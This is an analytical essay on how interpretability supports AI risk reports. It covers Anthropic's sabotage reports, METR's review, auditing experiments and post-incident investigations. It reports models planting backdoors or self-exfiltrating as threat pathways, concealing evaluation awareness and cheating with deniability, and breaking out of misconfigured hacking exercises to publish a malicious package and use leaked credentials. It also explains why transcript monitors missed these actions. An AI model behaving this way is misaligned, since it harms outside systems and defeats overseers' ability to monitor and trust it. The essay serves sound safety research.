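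So in this part of the argument, interpretability was a fallback for when past experience stops being a good guide. In its summary, Anthropic bases the conclusion on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. Evidence from the model's internals could have strengthened the points about abilities and goals, but the conclusion would very probably have stood without it.

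After establishing the three claims, the company still went through nine pathways to catastrophe one by one. These pathways included a model planting backdoors in code to help future models, poisoning those models' training data, and copying itself to outside computers.

#### What the outside reviewers doubted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and questioned Anthropic's staff. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. It agreed fully with Claim 1 and "mostly" with Claims 2 and 3.

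METR's main disagreement was about reasoning too brief to need writing down. A plan to sabotage an experiment over several hours probably requires written reasoning, which a monitor can read. But a model can conclude that it is being tested and should behave well while writing almost nothing. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of such "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests revealing it. Anthropic had also disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, so a transcript that shows no misaligned reasoning is less reassuring.

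METR considered hidden reasoning of this kind unlikely in Opus 4, again because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. But it had identified the case in which interpretability would be hardest to replace, because reasoning that a model never writes down leaves a trace only in its activations.

#### Why three independent arguments did not work

Anthropic originally planned a different kind of document, which Bowman, who led the work, describes as three largely separate arguments, any of which would be enough. Evidence about capability would show that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage. Evidence about alignment, perhaps including interpretability, would show that it never intended to. Evidence about control would show that the company would stop it if it tried.

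None of the safety arguments held up alone. Without monitoring, current models can do a fair amount of harm by simple means. Bowman is fairly convinced that current models have no latent malign intentions, but can't rule out that something in a particular conversation will make a model act out of character. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed for a convincing argument from control.

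The pilot report therefore makes a few dozen small claims and combines them differently for each pathway. This loses the advantage of independent claims, because one mistake can weaken several at once. If Opus 4 had been better at hiding its reasoning than Anthropic thought, both the monitoring and the evidence about its goals would have been weaker.

An interpretability result that can't show that a model is safe may still support one of the several dozen claims in a safety case. Bowman says the exercise showed that an interpretability method the company had not been prioritising could make part of its case much stronger.

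### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called "Model 2", among others, gives interpretability a central role in its definition of misalignment. The definition, quoted in full in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It suggests that the person might reach this understanding with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Under this definition, a model that schemes while producing a harmless answer is misaligned. Anthropic must therefore use existing tools to argue that its models are free of something defined by what an ideal inspection would find.

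The report splits the risk into three parts: misalignment that the company already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is *pervasive*, and unknown severe misalignment that is *context-dependent*. Pervasive means that it appears across many kinds of input, so that testing should reveal it. For each part,

risk = (probability that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

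Most of the remaining claims argue that one of these factors is small.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests in which models were poor at reasoning silently and at hiding actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Claim 1, earlier models, the alignment assessment |
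| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
| 5. The company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would have to try repeatedly, and monitors would catch it |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Less the safeguards than the argument that such misalignment is unlikely to exist (Claim 3) |

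Two further claims are that the company has considered enough pathways, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment.

Claim 1 serves the same purpose as Claim 2 did in the pilot. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false. Most of the support for it comes from tests, and a model with covert abilities might recognise a test and hold back. thezvi finds some reassurance on this point in evidence from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English passages.

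#### What a clean assessment is worth

Claim 3 depends on the alignment assessment, the collection of tests and audits that Anthropic runs on a model before release. Anthropic argues that it would have had many opportunities to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, and that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines the assessment. thezvi replies that a dangerously misaligned model would undermine the assessment much more than an ordinary one would.

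The reply is that a pass is strong evidence only if a misaligned model would probably fail. Suppose that, before any testing, the chance that a model is severely misaligned is 1%, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%. If it would pass nine times in ten because it recognises the tests, the chance only falls to 0.9%. Measuring how often ordinary Claude models recognise tests doesn't show which pass rate is right, because the rate that matters is that of a misaligned model, which nobody has observed.

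Interpretability could help because a misaligned model might have less control over its activations than over its answers, but how much it helps depends on how often the tools miss misalignment. The best-equipped automated auditor in Anthropic's experiments identified a planted motivation at most 15% of the time. If an inspection caught severely misaligned models at that rate, a clean result would lower a 1% chance of severe misalignment to 0.85%. The 15% figure probably understates the tools' ability a little, since the auditor had to identify the motivation and not merely notice that something was wrong, but a clean inspection would still add little at any similar rate.

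The August conclusion would therefore probably hold without interpretability, which is mainly used to answer one objection to the tests. If Claim 1 failed, the company would need internal evidence far more, but the evidence it has would not be strong enough to replace that claim.

Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" for a different reason. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic likewise says it became more uncertain after what its models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. There was also less external review than the year before. The trust that oversees the company could have requested a review of the report but did not.

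### Tests on planted faults

The best-known auditing game is the one Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Their model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, because it was motivated to do whatever it believed the automated judges in its training rated highly, including things it had read that they wrongly favoured.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, adversarial prompting, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

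That result is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The data contained documents describing the judges' supposed biases, so a team that found a suggestive feature could look for the text behind it. The automated auditor that later did much worse had no access to the data. A motivation that arose by accident in ordinary training might not be traceable to such explicit documents.

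In the early 2026 exercise with three saboteurs, the detections came from what the models wrote and did, so behavioural auditing deserves most of the credit. But the saboteurs were overt, and a model that was careful about what its transcripts revealed would be a harder test of behavioural auditing and a better test of interpretability.

### White-box findings in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Interpretability now appears regularly in Anthropic's cards, but its role in the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 was experimental. Anthropic writes in that model's card that it "experimented with interpretability methods", including activation oracles and attribution graphs.

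Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April, contained more specific findings. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, researchers who examined the model's internals found that it privately considered it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Reading the transcripts alone would have missed many of these cases, and the finding affects how much the rest of the card should be trusted.

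The other notable finding concerned an earlier version of the model, which had accidentally seen the answer to a question through an overly broad database query. It submitted the leaked value but widened its stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the same notes, reports that features for rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the time. The output of a tool that puts activations into words included a description of a strategy of cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability".

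Here the internal evidence supported an interpretation of the model's visible behaviour. Without that evidence, a charitable reader might have taken the wider margin for ordinary caution. Anthropic didn't see this behaviour in the final version, and was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its task by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts to behave badly in others. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect and could help predict it. Google DeepMind reported in early 2026 that it had deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. OpenAI's feature helps diagnose a fault and DeepMind's probes detect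 misuse, but neither describes how the model works in a way that an inspector could compare with requirements.

### Explaining an incident afterwards

The most detailed use of interpretability on a real failure followed the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the exercises, so they did. In four incidents, the models broke into real systems.

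The worst incident involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation. It later decided it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, and investigated again. It read the written reasoning, questioned the model at various points in the transcript, reran it from those points with edited evidence, and applied interpretability tools.

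#### What the behavioural experiments found

The most informative results came from experiments on the model's inputs and answers. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way.

They then edited the evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. With signs that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload it.

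By changing the input, the researchers in effect checked the model's workings against a requirement: whether a target is real must influence whether the model attacks it. Anthropic had not written this requirement down beforehand, but anyone could have done so without looking at the model. With a recovered design, an inspector could have looked for a path from "this may be real" to the choice of action and found it weak or missing, possibly before the incident.

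#### What the interpretability tools added

The tools also tested whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. One tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Most of the signal was therefore present even when the model had not made that claim.

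Natural language autoencoders produced a passage indicating that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions for which Claude explicitly referred to a simulation. Because the method is known to invent details, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often it produces such passages when Claude really is in a simulation.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's 2,430 answers to their questions and found a stable signal in 103. One passage described the model as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers point out that this might just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

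The researchers tried a control with the internal research model, which caused another of the incidents. They asked whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If those were only the remaining 15 of the 225, there would be about an even chance of finding none even if the signal were equally common among them.

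Anthropic says the evidence from inside Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems right. The investigators trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because they have more experience interpreting them, and are less sure of interpretability and the reruns. This ranking is awkward here because the written reasoning was itself in doubt.

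#### Missing it beforehand

Anthropic's assessment before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. When the company later built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. The difference could have been found before release, but no earlier test had combined an impossible task with mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real.

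Monitoring had a related weakness. One of the company's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%. Classifiers that look for hacking of any kind, whatever the model believes, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth. But developers switch these classifiers off for hacking exercises, because they would block the exercise itself.

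In response, Anthropic has added behavioural tests for the faults it found, improved its monitors, and changed its training environments. METR is to investigate the incidents independently.

No developer in these cases used interpretability to provide a design that a model could be verified against. Developers regularly use it to corroborate other evidence, especially when judging whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. It also helps investigators explain misbehaviour they have already found, though in the most serious case so far they gave its results less weight than the model's own written account.
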